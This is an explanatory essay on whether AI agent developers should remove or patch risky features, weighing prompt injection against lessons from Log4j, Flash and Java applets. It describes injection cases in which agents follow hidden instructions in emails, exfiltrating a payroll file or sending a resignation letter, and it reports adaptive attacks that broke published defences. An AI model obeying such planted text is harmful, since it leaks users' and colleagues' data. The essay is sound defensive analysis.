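# When AI developers should remove agent features rather than patch them

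## The choice between removing a feature and repairing it

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software, such as browsing websites, sending email, editing files or running code. Attackers can exploit some of an agent's features to harm its users. A developer who learns of such a weakness can repair the feature, restrict it or remove it. Software makers faced the same choice with the Flash and Java plug-ins in web browsers and with macros, the small programs inside Office documents. They spent years on repairs and then switched off much or all of each feature.

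### What an agent can do, and how far alone

Researchers have no agreed definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s, and the leading companies still stress different properties. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes models that direct their own processes and tool use. The definition above is close to the one in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines an agent as a compound software system that contains at least one AI model and operates and acts in an environment. It suits security questions because it draws attention to what the agent can do, and so to what its developer has connected it to.

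Tool access means the outside functions and accounts that an agent may use, from a calculator to a person's whole mailbox. Rendering turns a model's text output into live content on the screen, such as images, links or diagrams. It can also send data out, because a program that shows an image from the web must first contact the server that holds it. Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person approving each step.

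A developer can set an agent's autonomy and tool access separately. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that has a great deal of autonomy but few tools, since it runs unsupervised in the background all day but can only call a calculator. Another agent may have many tools but constantly stop to ask its user for advice. Feng and colleagues rank autonomy in five levels by the user's role, from operator, who makes the plans and most of the decisions, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A developer worried about an agent can therefore move it down a level and leave its tools alone, or remove a tool and let it keep working unattended.

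### One email, one hidden sentence

In one hypothetical case, a bookkeeper uses an AI assistant that can read her mailbox, search her files and send email. She asks it to summarise her unread messages. One is an invoice from a stranger, containing a sentence, invisible on her screen, that tells AI assistants to find the latest payroll file and email it to an outside address. The assistant reads the hidden sentence, treats it as part of its task, sends the file and then gives her a normal summary.

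The hidden sentence is a prompt injection, text planted in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. The assistant exfiltrated the payroll file, meaning it sent private data to an outsider. Tool access let the assistant open the file and send the mail, and autonomy let it do both without asking. If the assistant had lacked a sending tool, the attacker might have used rendering instead. The hidden text could have included an instruction to display an image whose web address contained the salary figures, and loading the image would have sent them out.

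OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's own researchers produced against its browser agent. An AI model they had trained to search for weaknesses found the attack, which began with a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read that email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Criminals use the method too. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that the security company Barracuda analysed phishing emails containing a conventional lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. In another example from Barracuda, an invoice contained hidden text instructing the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as an urgent item in its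 summary. Barracuda did not say how common such emails are.

Prompt injection is hard to patch because language models don't separate instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack in which text typed into a web form ran as a command in the site's database. David C points out that database software can keep commands and data strictly apart, and that developers who use this separation stop the attack at its root. A language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next. He therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever totally mitigate prompt injection, and OpenAI likewise calls it unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

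### From a warning label to full removal

Developers choosing between removing and patching a feature have at least eight options. The table illustrates them with one feature of the bookkeeper's assistant, its ability to send email by itself, and starts with the option that changes the feature least.

| Response | What the developer does | What the hidden sentence can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
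| Warning label | Tells users that an email may contain text that misdirects the assistant | Everything it could before |
| Patch | Strips invisible text from messages before the assistant reads them | Nothing in this form; the same words in visible text may still work |
| Mitigation | Filters suspicious emails and asks the user to approve each outgoing message | A leak, if the filter misses the email and the user clicks "yes" |
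| Narrower scope | Lets the assistant send only to addresses inside the company | A leak to the wrong colleague |
| Default-off | Ships the assistant with sending switched off | Everything, against those who switch it on |
| Removal for some users | Withdraws sending from accounts that handle payroll | Everything, against everyone else |
| Substitute | Withdraws sending, but lets the assistant write drafts that the user sends from her own mail program | A bad draft, which she may or may not notice |
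| Removal for all | Withdraws sending and offers nothing in its place | No email; a misleading summary at most |

A patch is a change that closes one specific flaw and leaves the feature working. Where a complete one exists it is hard to beat. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, observes that patches, updates and upgrades are the only responses that can eliminate a vulnerability completely without removing functionality. A mitigation is weaker in one respect and broader in another: it makes harm rarer or smaller while the feature stays, and it may work against attacks that nobody has seen yet. (NIST uses the word more loosely, and counts disabling a vulnerable feature as mitigation. Here that is removal.)

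Mitigations also have drawbacks, and *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) compares several. Cleaning the agent's inputs takes little effort and offers broad but imperfect protection. Sandboxing, which confines the agent to a restricted environment, sharply limits the damage it can do, but it may block legitimate work and cannot prevent prompt injection by itself. Filtering the agent's outputs can catch a leak before it gets out but doesn't fix the cause.

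Removal makes a feature unavailable, for everyone or for a stated group or setting, so that no model behaviour can bring it back. A developer who only instructs the model never to send email has not removed the feature, because an injected instruction may override the developer's. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) rightly distinguish guardrails, which control whether an attempted action may go ahead, from withholding a tool, which controls whether the agent can attempt the action at all. Their example is an agent asked to summarise a message, which doesn't need a tool for sending, forwarding or deleting messages. Withholding a tool counts as removal only if the software around the model refuses every call to it, even when the model calls it by name.

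Iyer and Babu also show that removal can be temporary. Their system hides a risky tool until the task needs it and there is trusted evidence of permission, such as the user's confirmation of a recipient. On their benchmark, this eliminated injected calls to high-risk tools, and the pattern held across seven commercially hosted models. But the defense failed completely when the attacker's text could forge the confirmation, so its safety depends on how reliably the system checks permission before restoring the tool.

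A default-off feature still exists, but a user or administrator must switch it on. Microsoft combined default-off with a warning label and a narrower scope in a single release of agents for Windows 11. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* warns that malicious content in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead to data exfiltration. Only an administrator can turn the setting on, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users*. SecurityWeek reported that the agents also run under their own accounts, with restricted access to folders.

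Such combinations are normal. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave an early list of what a developer can do about an AI model that turns out to be dangerous after release. They included options ranging from blocking individual users, through limiting autonomy and tool use, to pulling the model from the market, and expected developers to combine these options to fit the threat. For instance, a developer might limit autonomy only where the stakes are high.

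The table orders the options by how much of the feature survives, which does not always match how safe they are. A patch for a simple programming mistake may prevent more harm than a default-off setting that nearly everyone switches on. Still, workplace safety guidance gives some support for the general order. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, ranks eliminating a hazard first, substituting something safer second, and engineering controls such as barriers third, because these work without much human effort. Training and protective equipment come last. Warning labels and approval prompts belong near the bottom, since they work only while somebody is paying attention.

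NIOSH adds two cautions that also apply here. Elimination and substitution are easiest at the design stage and can be the hardest measures to fit into a process already running, and most developers discover flaws after their product is running. A substitute can also bring its own risks; for example, the bookkeeper may get used to sending drafts unread. The comparison is limited because an attacker, unlike a toxic solvent, looks for ways around the protections.

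### Two opposite errors

A developer can keep a feature that no available repair will make safe, and David C fears this will happen on a large scale. Websites added databases long before most of them defended those databases from attack. Attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults took hold. Companies are now building language models into most applications in much the same way. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the risk left after mitigation may be a bad use for a language model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, goes further. It tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly,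 this guidance rules out the bookkeeper's assistant.

Developers can also make the opposite mistake of removing a feature they could have made safe, and recent results make this a serious possibility. *AgentCap* (2026) tests a layer of software that checks each tool call an agent makes and rejects those that lack a required earlier step or contain details that no trusted source supports. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in an agent's working material, the layer reduced the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 33% to 0%. The agent still completed 75.0% of its tasks under attack, compared with 75.7% without the layer. Removing the tools instead would have prevented the agent from doing this work without making it measurably safer on this test.

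On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the same layer again cut successful attacks on GPT-5.4 to zero, but task completion fell from 73% to 65%. With the older GPT-4o, 5% of attacks on AgentDojo and almost 9% on InjecAgent still succeeded.

*RAISED* (2026) instead trains the model itself to resist attacks. For one of its two models, Nemotron, this cut the attack success rate to 0.5% on AgentDojo and 1.9% on a benchmark called AgentDyn, with little loss of usefulness. The paper also explains that a low attack rate proves little alone, because a defence can achieve one by making the agent less likely to act at all. Such a defence partly removes the feature without anyone announcing it. An earlier training method, SecAlign++, gave the other model similar protection but left it completing 46% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks, compared with 60% under *RAISED*.

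Such numbers can understate the risk, because a benchmark contains only the attacks its makers thought of. OpenAI's automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. Even if the 0.5% rate held in the real world, an attacker who reached 10,000 assistants with one email could expect about fifty successes. That may be tolerable for a tool that adds calendar entries, but it is hard to see how it could be for one that moves money.

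The two errors also harm different people. When a developer keeps an unsafe feature, users and third parties lose data or money. In the invented case, the people harmed most are the bookkeeper's colleagues, whose salaries are in the file. They didn't choose the assistant and can't change its settings. The developer bears only part of the harm, and bears it later, through lost trust, legal claims and emergency work.

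Removing a feature unnecessarily does immediate harm to users, including the many who would never have encountered an attack, to businesses that have built products on the feature, and to the developer. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a whole model, the extreme case, can break customers' applications and drive those customers to competitors, and that in some industries the interruption could lead to deaths. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before much else depended on either. They worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as dependence on them grows.

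A developer that removes a feature bears the loss of any customers who leave, while much of the damage from a leak falls on other people. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to keep too many features. After a public breach, it may instead remove a feature because that is the quickest way to be seen acting, whether or not the feature could be repaired.

To decide well, a developer first determines whether the flaw is a mistake in the code or part of how the feature works. The developer then estimates what users would lose without the feature and weighs that loss against the harm that removal would prevent once attackers have adjusted. The result may differ for rendering, tool access and autonomy. If removal is the better choice, the developer still has to remove the feature without leaving the people who depend on it without an alternative, and decide what evidence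 would justify bringing it back.

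## Is the flaw a bug or part of how the feature works?

Patching works best when a feature has a limited number of flaws. If a feature has thirty programming mistakes and its developer fixes two a month, users are at risk for fifteen months, after which the feature is safe. But if the feature does something dangerous by design, each patch blocks one way to exploit it and attackers look for another, so users may be about as exposed after the thirtieth patch as they were after the first. Before committing to more patches, a developer therefore needs to know whether patching is reducing the number of flaws left or whether the feature's design keeps producing new ones.

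### Do flaws run out?

Researchers who have tried to measure this for whole operating systems disagree. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla tested whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities leaves fewer of them for criminals to find, as most of the industry assumed.

He assumes that each release of a program ships with a fixed number of flaws, N. If researchers are equally likely to find any of them next, discoveries slow down as fewer flaws remain, and the expected rate of discovery at time t after release is N·b·e^(−bt), where b measures how quickly people find flaws. A falling curve therefore indicates that the flaws are running out, while a flat one indicates that there are so many that repairs barely reduce the number.

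Rescorla took his data from ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities run by NIST. He first followed four releases, Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 known flaws each. He found no statistically significant decline in any of them using regressions. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear fall. Pooling all 1,391 usable flaws produced a downward curve, but pooling exaggerates depletion because recent programs have not existed long enough to have old flaws. Even his most favourable estimate was a half-life of about two and a half years.

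He concluded only that the data could not rule out an endless supply of flaws. He also had no measure of how hard people were looking for them.

Two years later Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, found the opposite in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They chose it because if flaws were not running out there, they were presumably not running out in less careful projects either. Using the project's complete version history, they traced 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 to the release that introduced each one. Of these, 87 had been present from the start of the study. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Using a fitted model, they estimated that the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days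 at the end, and that about two thirds of the original flaws had been found.

The original flaws were being depleted, but slowly. Half of those that people eventually reported took more than two and a half years to surface, even though the developers had extensively audited the system's security shortly before the study began.

Ozment and Schechter attribute the disagreement partly to ICAT, which did not reliably record when a flaw first appeared and could leave out older affected versions. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Rescorla knew about the missing versions and argued that they make flaws look younger than they are. That should have made depletion look faster, yet he still found little. Ozment and Schechter counted some bundles of fixes from outside suppliers as single flaws, which they admit may have made the decline look steeper. It seems more likely that products differ,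 and that flaws run out where people keep looking for them. A later extension supports the view that flaws run out. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine, and found that both became less vulnerable with age, although newer code was not necessarily more secure.

A developer can apply this method to a single feature by counting only flaws that were present on a chosen date, which excludes any introduced by later code, and checking whether reports of them fall over time. A fall is a good sign only if equally capable people are still looking for flaws. Most agent features are too new to have enough reports to show a trend, so their developers have to look at what caused each flaw instead, as the developers of Log4j did in December 2021.

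### Log4j: two repairs in four days

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record their activity, and developers have built it into thousands of software packages. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a member of the open-source community asked for a new kind of "lookup" in July 2013 and supplied the code. Lookups are short expressions that Log4j replaces with values it fetches. The new lookup could fetch values through JNDI, a standard Java interface for finding data and objects by name, including on other computers.

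Log4j resolved lookups even inside the messages it was recording, and programs routinely record text that strangers have typed. A stranger could therefore type a lookup that made a program fetch and run code from a server the stranger controlled. The project team had reviewed the code, and it worked as designed. But Log4j treated text as an instruction when it should only have stored it, which is also what goes wrong in prompt injection.

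An engineer at Alibaba reported the problem privately on 24 November 2021. The default settings in version 2.15.0, released on 10 December, turned off message lookups and allowed one important kind of JNDI connection only to the local machine. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts the project, soon acknowledged in *Apache Log4j CVEs* that this fix was incomplete in some non-default configurations. It first described the remaining flaw as a way to crash a program. The Apache Logging Services security page now rates its severity 9.0 out of 10, because attackers could use it to run code in some environments.

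Some of the workarounds used by people who could not upgrade also failed. Renato Marinho of Morphus Labs relayed Apache's explanation that other code paths still led to message lookups. Apache also warned that there might be further ways in, which meant its developers could not list every route to the feature.

On 13 December the developers stopped trying to guard the routes and removed message lookups in version 2.16.0. They also turned JNDI off by default because, according to Apache Log4j's release announcement, leaving it on was an "undue risk" to users. The announcement presented the removal as extra hardening that users did not strictly need to fix the original flaw, and The Register (2021) likewise described it as a step taken "for good measure". The developers also objected to the feature's design. In the Apache Log4j issue-tracker entry *Message lookups should be disabled by default*,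 they complained that lookups in messages were confusing and blurred the line between the interface that programs write to and the software behind it.

Two more flaws followed that month. One could crash a program through lookups still allowed in the logging configuration. The other could be exploited only by an attacker who could already edit that configuration. Apache rated both as medium and fixed each narrowly, the first by stopping an endless loop and the second by limiting where one component could connect. Two cases are few, but these look like ordinary bugs in the parts the developers had kept.

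Because the fix came in steps, defenders had to return to the same systems for each new version, and the Cyber Safety Review Board reported "patching fatigue" among them. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response. If the first release had gone as far as the second, defenders would have had one fewer round of patching. The developers could hardly have known this on 10 December, with attacks already under way, but they had known since November that the feature was working as designed.

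### Why a language model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Two clean repairs available in other software have no equivalent inside a language model. Log4j's developers could delete the code that searched messages for expressions. Database developers can use a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with blanks in it and supplies the values separately.

Because the model reads everything as one run of text, a developer can only influence how it treats each part. The developer can mark where a stranger's email begins and ends, and can train the model to give less weight to commands found there. Both measures make the model less likely to obey the stranger, but neither makes it impossible. David C describes them as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none.

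A strict separation would also make agents less useful. Someone who asks an agent to "deal with the requests in my inbox" wants it to act on text that other people wrote. The agent must judge which requests are legitimate, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement with a polite message. Even perfect labels showing who wrote each sentence would not solve this problem.

David C thinks the comparison with database attacks misleads developers for this reason. He prefers the comparison with a confused deputy, the security term for a trusted program that someone with less authority tricks into using its powers on their behalf. Developers can repair most confused deputies, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore thinks developers should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and rely more on ordinary software to limit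 the agent's actions. He likes the rule that an agent reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the bookkeeper's assistant would lose access to the payroll file while reading a stranger's invoice. Designs such as CaMeL build limits of this general kind around the model.

He also warns against filters that look for known malicious phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways. He argued this from how the models work, but researchers had tested it two months earlier.

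### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried to break twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences dealt with prompt injection, and two mainly with jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the model's rules. The defences' designers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks or against automated methods not adapted to the particular defence.

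Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt to the defence. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed a text, scored how close it came to succeeding and used the score to propose better ones. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. The table gives their results for eight of the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | How often attacks succeeded |
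|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Marks off trusted text; repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% with fixed attacks, above 95% with adaptive ones |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% with fixed attacks, 96% with adaptive ones |
| Protect AI Detector; PromptGuard; Model Armor | A separate detector screens text for injections | Above 90% with adaptive attacks |
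| PIGuard | Another detector of the same general type | 71% with adaptive attacks |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76% with adaptive attacks, 95% if the attacker knew the design |

On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario. Many of the texts that got past the detectors did not look harmful or clearly intended to override the user. A detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

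These figures do not measure how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. The attackers had generous computing budgets, and when attacking detectors they could see the confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are still worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks. The benchmarks also varied, so ranking the defences by these figures would be wrong.

Diagnosis, though, calls for a strong attacker, because the question is whether the attacker runs out of attacks that work. That did not happen with any of the four approaches tested: prompting, training, filtering and hiding information from the attacker. With the prompting defences, the researchers saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and those that worked without it, whereas fixing a bug at least stops the attack that used it.

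### Managing a problem that stays open

OpenAI accepts that prompt injection will persist, but it does not regard this as a reason to withdraw its browser agent. Fortune (2025) quotes its admission that the agent mode in its Atlas browser "expands the security threat surface", and VentureBeat reports that OpenAI acknowledges even sophisticated defences cannot guarantee protection every time. OpenAI compares the problem to scams, which also never go away. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* quotes a more hopeful part of the same statement, that a "rapid response loop" can keep reducing the risk in practice. The company searches for new attacks itself, hoping to find them before criminals do, and trains the agent against them.

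The tool-checking layer AgentCap and the training method RAISED both had low attack rates on AgentDojo, which gives this hope some support, but AgentCap's result deserves more trust. MetaSecAlign also relies on training, and its attack rate on AgentDojo was only 2% until Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to it. A low score there therefore doesn't show that a trained defence will last. AgentCap checks the agent's actions outside the model, so an attacker who persuades the model still has to get past the check. If AgentCap's result holds up against adaptive attackers, developers could make a feature safe even though the model inside it can still be confused.

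### What a 1% success rate allows

Attackers can try more than once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Lowering the rate to 0.1% reduces the chance to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance. To keep the chance below 5% over 10,000 attempts, a developer would need to cut the success rate per attempt to about one in 200,000.

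No ordinary benchmark can demonstrate a rate that low. If a defence stops all 1,000 independent attacks in a test, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts has about a 26% chance of getting through. A test in which no attacks succeed is therefore better evidence when the developer can also explain why the attack cannot work.

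Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the danger. It understates the danger when attackers learn from their failures, as happened in the automated attacks on MetaSecAlign. An attacker can also practise on their own account, where the eventual victim doesn't see the attempts.

An average success rate of 1% can describe two different situations. Every malicious text might work once in a hundred tries, or one text in a hundred might work every time and the rest never. In the second situation, resending a failed text gains the attacker nothing, so the formula overstates the risk from repetition. But whoever finds the working text can use it on everyone who has the same agent in the same setup, until the developer blocks it. The average number of victims per email is the same in both situations, but in the second they may all be hit within one afternoon.

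Defenders can also limit the number of attempts. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need to refine an attack before it works, and their failures may reveal them. If a developer blocks a sender after five failed attempts, an attacker with a 1% success rate has about a 5% chance of succeeding from each address. Blocking is less effective for email because new addresses are easy to get.

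### Signs that point each way

A developer rarely has a seven-year record to study, but several signs are visible within weeks of the first few reports.

| What to look at | Points to a bug | Points to the feature itself |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | The code did something its designers never meant it to do | The code did what they meant, for the wrong person |
| Causes of successive flaws | Unrelated mistakes | The same behaviour, reached by a new path |
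| What the repair guarantees | A rule that holds for every input | A lower chance of failure |
| Old attacks after the repair | They stay dead | They work again after rewording |
| New reports while the search effort holds steady | They become rarer | They keep coming |
| Effect of a complete repair on normal use | Users notice nothing | Users lose something they wanted |

The third row deserves the most weight. Counts of reports depend on who is looking, and a year with few reports may only mean that researchers have moved on to another product. A rule that holds for every input doesn't depend on anyone's effort. A parameterised query provides such a rule, as does software that refuses every call to a withdrawn tool, but a model that has learned to be suspicious doesn't.

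The signs can conflict. Message lookups worked as intended, which suggested the feature itself was the problem, but the first fix seemed reasonable until people found more paths to the same behaviour. Leaks through images in AI replies have recurred in much the same way. A developer who sees a second flaw with the same cause as the first should list every path to the dangerous behaviour before writing another patch. If the team can't complete the list, it should treat the feature as the source of the flaws.

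The diagnosis also applies to the model and its tools in combination. An agent that can only use a calculator is as easy to confuse as one that can send email, but a stranger who confuses it can only make it return a wrong sum. A developer may therefore be able to repair a feature even when nobody can fully repair the model, by placing a firm rule between the model and the tool. Where no such rule exists, more patches will at best make attacks rarer, and whether that is good enough depends partly on how much people would lose if the feature were removed.

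## What removal costs: Flash and Java applets

Adobe's Flash Player and the Java browser plug-in both let a web page run programs on a visitor's computer. Criminals attacked both for years, and no major browser now runs either. There is no full accounting of what it cost to remove them, so any estimate has to draw on company filings, usage counts and the experience of organisations that had built on them.

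Removing Flash and Java applets caused three kinds of loss. Lost revenue is money that the feature's developer, or a business selling through the feature, stops earning. Migration cost is what people spend on rebuilding their work with something else. Lost content is material that nobody rebuilds. An estimate should count these separately because they fall on different people and to avoid counting a loss twice. For example, a studio that pays to rebuild a game keeps the revenue from it, so its loss is the cost of the rebuild plus any sales it missed in the meantime, not the game's whole income.

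### Flash, from nearly every browser to none

Flash brought animation, sound, video and webcam access to web pages when browsers could do little of this themselves. The Chromium Blog (2012), written by the developers of Google's Chrome browser, published statistics from more than 20 million users who had agreed to share them. Over 28 days, 99.9% of these users had loaded Flash at least once.

Flash also had many security flaws. eWeek's *Google to Phase Out Flash Player Support in Chrome* reports that researchers and vendors disclosed 314 in 2015 alone, nearly 40% of the total up to then, and that more than eight in ten allowed an attacker to run code. That July, Mozilla blocked Flash in its Firefox browser over a flaw that Adobe had not yet fixed, an episode pictured in Vanian's *Adobe Plans to Kill the Flash Media Player* (2017). Some of the rise came from more people looking for flaws,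 but after almost twenty years of repairs, the flaws showed no sign of running out.

Apple never allowed Flash on the iPhone. Its chief executive, Steve Jobs, defended the refusal in an open letter in April 2010, citing Flash's security record, its effect on battery life and its poor fit with touch screens. AppleInsider's *Adobe confirms it will no longer develop Flash for mobile browsers* quotes his argument that the number of media companies already offering content for Apple's devices showed that Flash was no longer needed to watch video.

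Adobe stopped developing Flash for mobile browsers in November 2011. Mike Chambers, who worked on Flash at Adobe, explained why in *Clarifications on Flash Player for Mobile Browsers* (Chambers, 2011). Apple refused to support Flash on its phones, so Flash would never reach everyone with a phone. Mobile browsers already supported HTML5, a newer version of the web's page language that can play video and draw animation without a plug-in. Phone owners looked for games in app stores. Adobe also had to do separate engineering work for every new combination of device and operating system. Chambers did not list security among the reasons, and he promised a "long term commitment" to Flash on desktop computers.

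Browser makers then restricted the desktop version step by step. In September 2015, Google made some Flash content run only if the user clicked on it. A year later, as Google's *Flash and Chrome* announced, Chrome began to block Flash that ran in the background, and in December 2016 it made HTML5 the default. On sites that worked only with Flash, Chrome asked for permission at the first visit. Fortune (2016) reported that Google planned to exempt the ten most popular sites from these prompts at first, so that users would not see too many.

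In July 2017 Adobe announced, together with Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, that it would stop updating and distributing Flash Player at the end of 2020. On 12 January 2021 it began blocking Flash content from running in the player. By then few people came across Flash on a typical day. According to Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome*, 80% of desktop Chrome users visited a site with Flash each day in 2014, and 17% did in July 2017. Parisa Tabriz, a director of engineering at Google, put the figure below 8% in early 2018, according to Fudzilla's *Flash gets old and runs out of steam* (2018).

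### What Adobe lost

Adobe gave Flash Player away. It earned money from the tools people used to make Flash content, and from companies such as Google whose software it offered alongside Flash downloads.

Adobe's *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2010, its annual report to US regulators, comes closest to putting a price on Flash. The division that included the Flash Player took in $178.9 million that year, about 5% of the company's revenue. This is only a rough guide, because the division also sold unrelated products, such as the web-development system ColdFusion, while Adobe listed its main Flash authoring tool with its creative software. *What the end of Flash means for Adobe* (Frommer, 2011) cites a Citi analyst's estimate that Flash drove about 7% of revenue in fiscal 2009, which would be roughly $206 million.

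Adobe stood to lose much less than that, because it could go on selling the tools. By late 2015, more than a third of the content made in Flash Professional already used HTML5, according to MacRumors' *Adobe Renaming 'Flash Professional' to ‘Animate’, Shifts Focus to HTML5* (2015). Adobe renamed the program Animate, and customers could keep paying for it while publishing in a format that needed no plug-in. Adobe had also chosen to give up some Flash income years before the removal. The division's revenue fell by $50.6 million in fiscal 2009, which Adobe attributed to dropping certain licence fees for Flash on phones.

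The revenue lost through the removal itself is unknown, because Adobe merged the division into a larger one in fiscal 2011 and stopped reporting its revenue separately just before the withdrawal began. Adobe's annual report for that year shows total revenue up 11%, to $4.2 billion. But the financial year ended on 2 December, less than four weeks after the announcement, which is too soon to tell whether leaving mobile Flash hurt revenue.

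The job cuts are just as hard to interpret. Adobe announced 750 of them, about 7% of its workforce, at the same time as the mobile decision, and the Los Angeles Times reported both in *Adobe ending mobile Flash Player, cutting 750 jobs* (2011). Adobe set aside $81.9 million for severance and closing offices, and wrote off $12.7 million of assets. But the Associated Press (2011) reported that the company was cutting jobs to concentrate on products for creating and marketing digital content. Ending mobile Flash was part of that change, and the filing does not show how much of the charges came from it. The share price is no better as a measure. Fox Business' *Adobe Plans Layoffs, Overhaul to Focus on Digital* reported a fall of almost 7% in after-hours trading, but investors were reacting to the whole reorganisation and to a lower profit forecast.

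An AI developer that sells many features under one subscription will have the same difficulty after removing one. It can get a better estimate beforehand by withdrawing the feature from a small, random group of customers and comparing their cancellation rate with everyone else's, provided the flaw is not too dangerous to leave open for the rest.

### Rebuilding Flash material

People outside Adobe bore most of the cost of migrating from Flash. In its 2017 announcement, *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content*, Adobe acknowledged that businesses in gaming, education and video had been built around Flash. Company training was especially exposed because course makers had published in Flash for more than a decade. On its e-learning site, Adobe (2017) advised organisations with large course libraries to start planning at once, although Flash's end was more than three years away.

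eWeek's *Adobe Phasing Out Flash Player, Will End Support in 2020* advised companies to sort their Flash material by its value. They should rewrite applications that were strategic or unique to the business, using modern web frameworks, and retire badly built applications and old marketing content. Under this advice a company pays to migrate what it values most and accepts the loss of the rest, so its spending on rewrites understates the total loss. In another respect the spending overstates it, because a rewritten application usually gains new functions that the company would have wanted anyway. There is no reliable total for this work, and simply adding up invoices would not produce one.

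Some organisations were still unprepared for the end of Flash in January 2021. The South African Revenue Service had tax forms that worked only in Flash, and released its own browser so that taxpayers could keep using them. At a railway depot in Dalian, China, staff lost access to software for planning train movements and restored it by installing an older version of Flash. People in both places kept running a player that Adobe no longer patched. Developers considering a removal should allow for the possibility that users who cannot migrate in time may do something less safe than what they did before.

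Lost content is the hardest of the three harms to measure. In *Adobe Flash on death row* (2017), the software company Spiria pointed out that Adobe had given no sign of offering a lasting way to open old Flash material. Spiria thought most of it was best forgotten, especially advertising and splash screens. But the rest included games, animations and teaching material, much of it free and made by people who had since moved on. Revenue is a poor measure of its value, and nobody was going to pay to rebuild it.

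Volunteers with the Flashpoint project saved tens of thousands of Flash games and animations. In November 2020, the Internet Archive began showing old Flash works through Ruffle, a program that imitates the Flash Player inside the browser's own protections, so people can see many of these works without the plug-in. Nobody knows how many works disappeared before anyone saved a copy.

### Java applets: blocked, then deleted

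An applet was a small Java program that the browser downloaded with a web page and ran through the Java plug-in. From 1996, a component called the Security Manager prevented each applet from opening files on the computer or connecting to any server except the one it came from, unless the user gave permission. Phil Race, an engineer on Oracle's Java team, describes this design in *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* (Race, 2025).

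This was designed as a firm rule outside the attacker's control, but flaws in Java let malicious applets switch the Security Manager off. In spring 2012, malware called Flashback infected about 600,000 Macs, largely through a Java flaw that Apple had been slow to patch. Attackers exploited more unpatched flaws in August 2012 and January 2013. After the January attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to disable Java in their browsers even if they had installed the fix. In February 2013, Facebook and Apple disclosed that attackers had used the plug-in to get into employees' computers.

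Browser makers acted before Oracle did. Apple and Mozilla blocked vulnerable versions of the Java plug-in in January 2013, and by September Chrome was blocking Java by default. Google then set out to remove NPAPI, the interface through which Java and most other plug-ins connected to the browser. The Chromium Blog's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013) blamed its 1990s design for crashes, security incidents and needlessly complex code. Chrome's own version of Flash did not use NPAPI, so it kept working.

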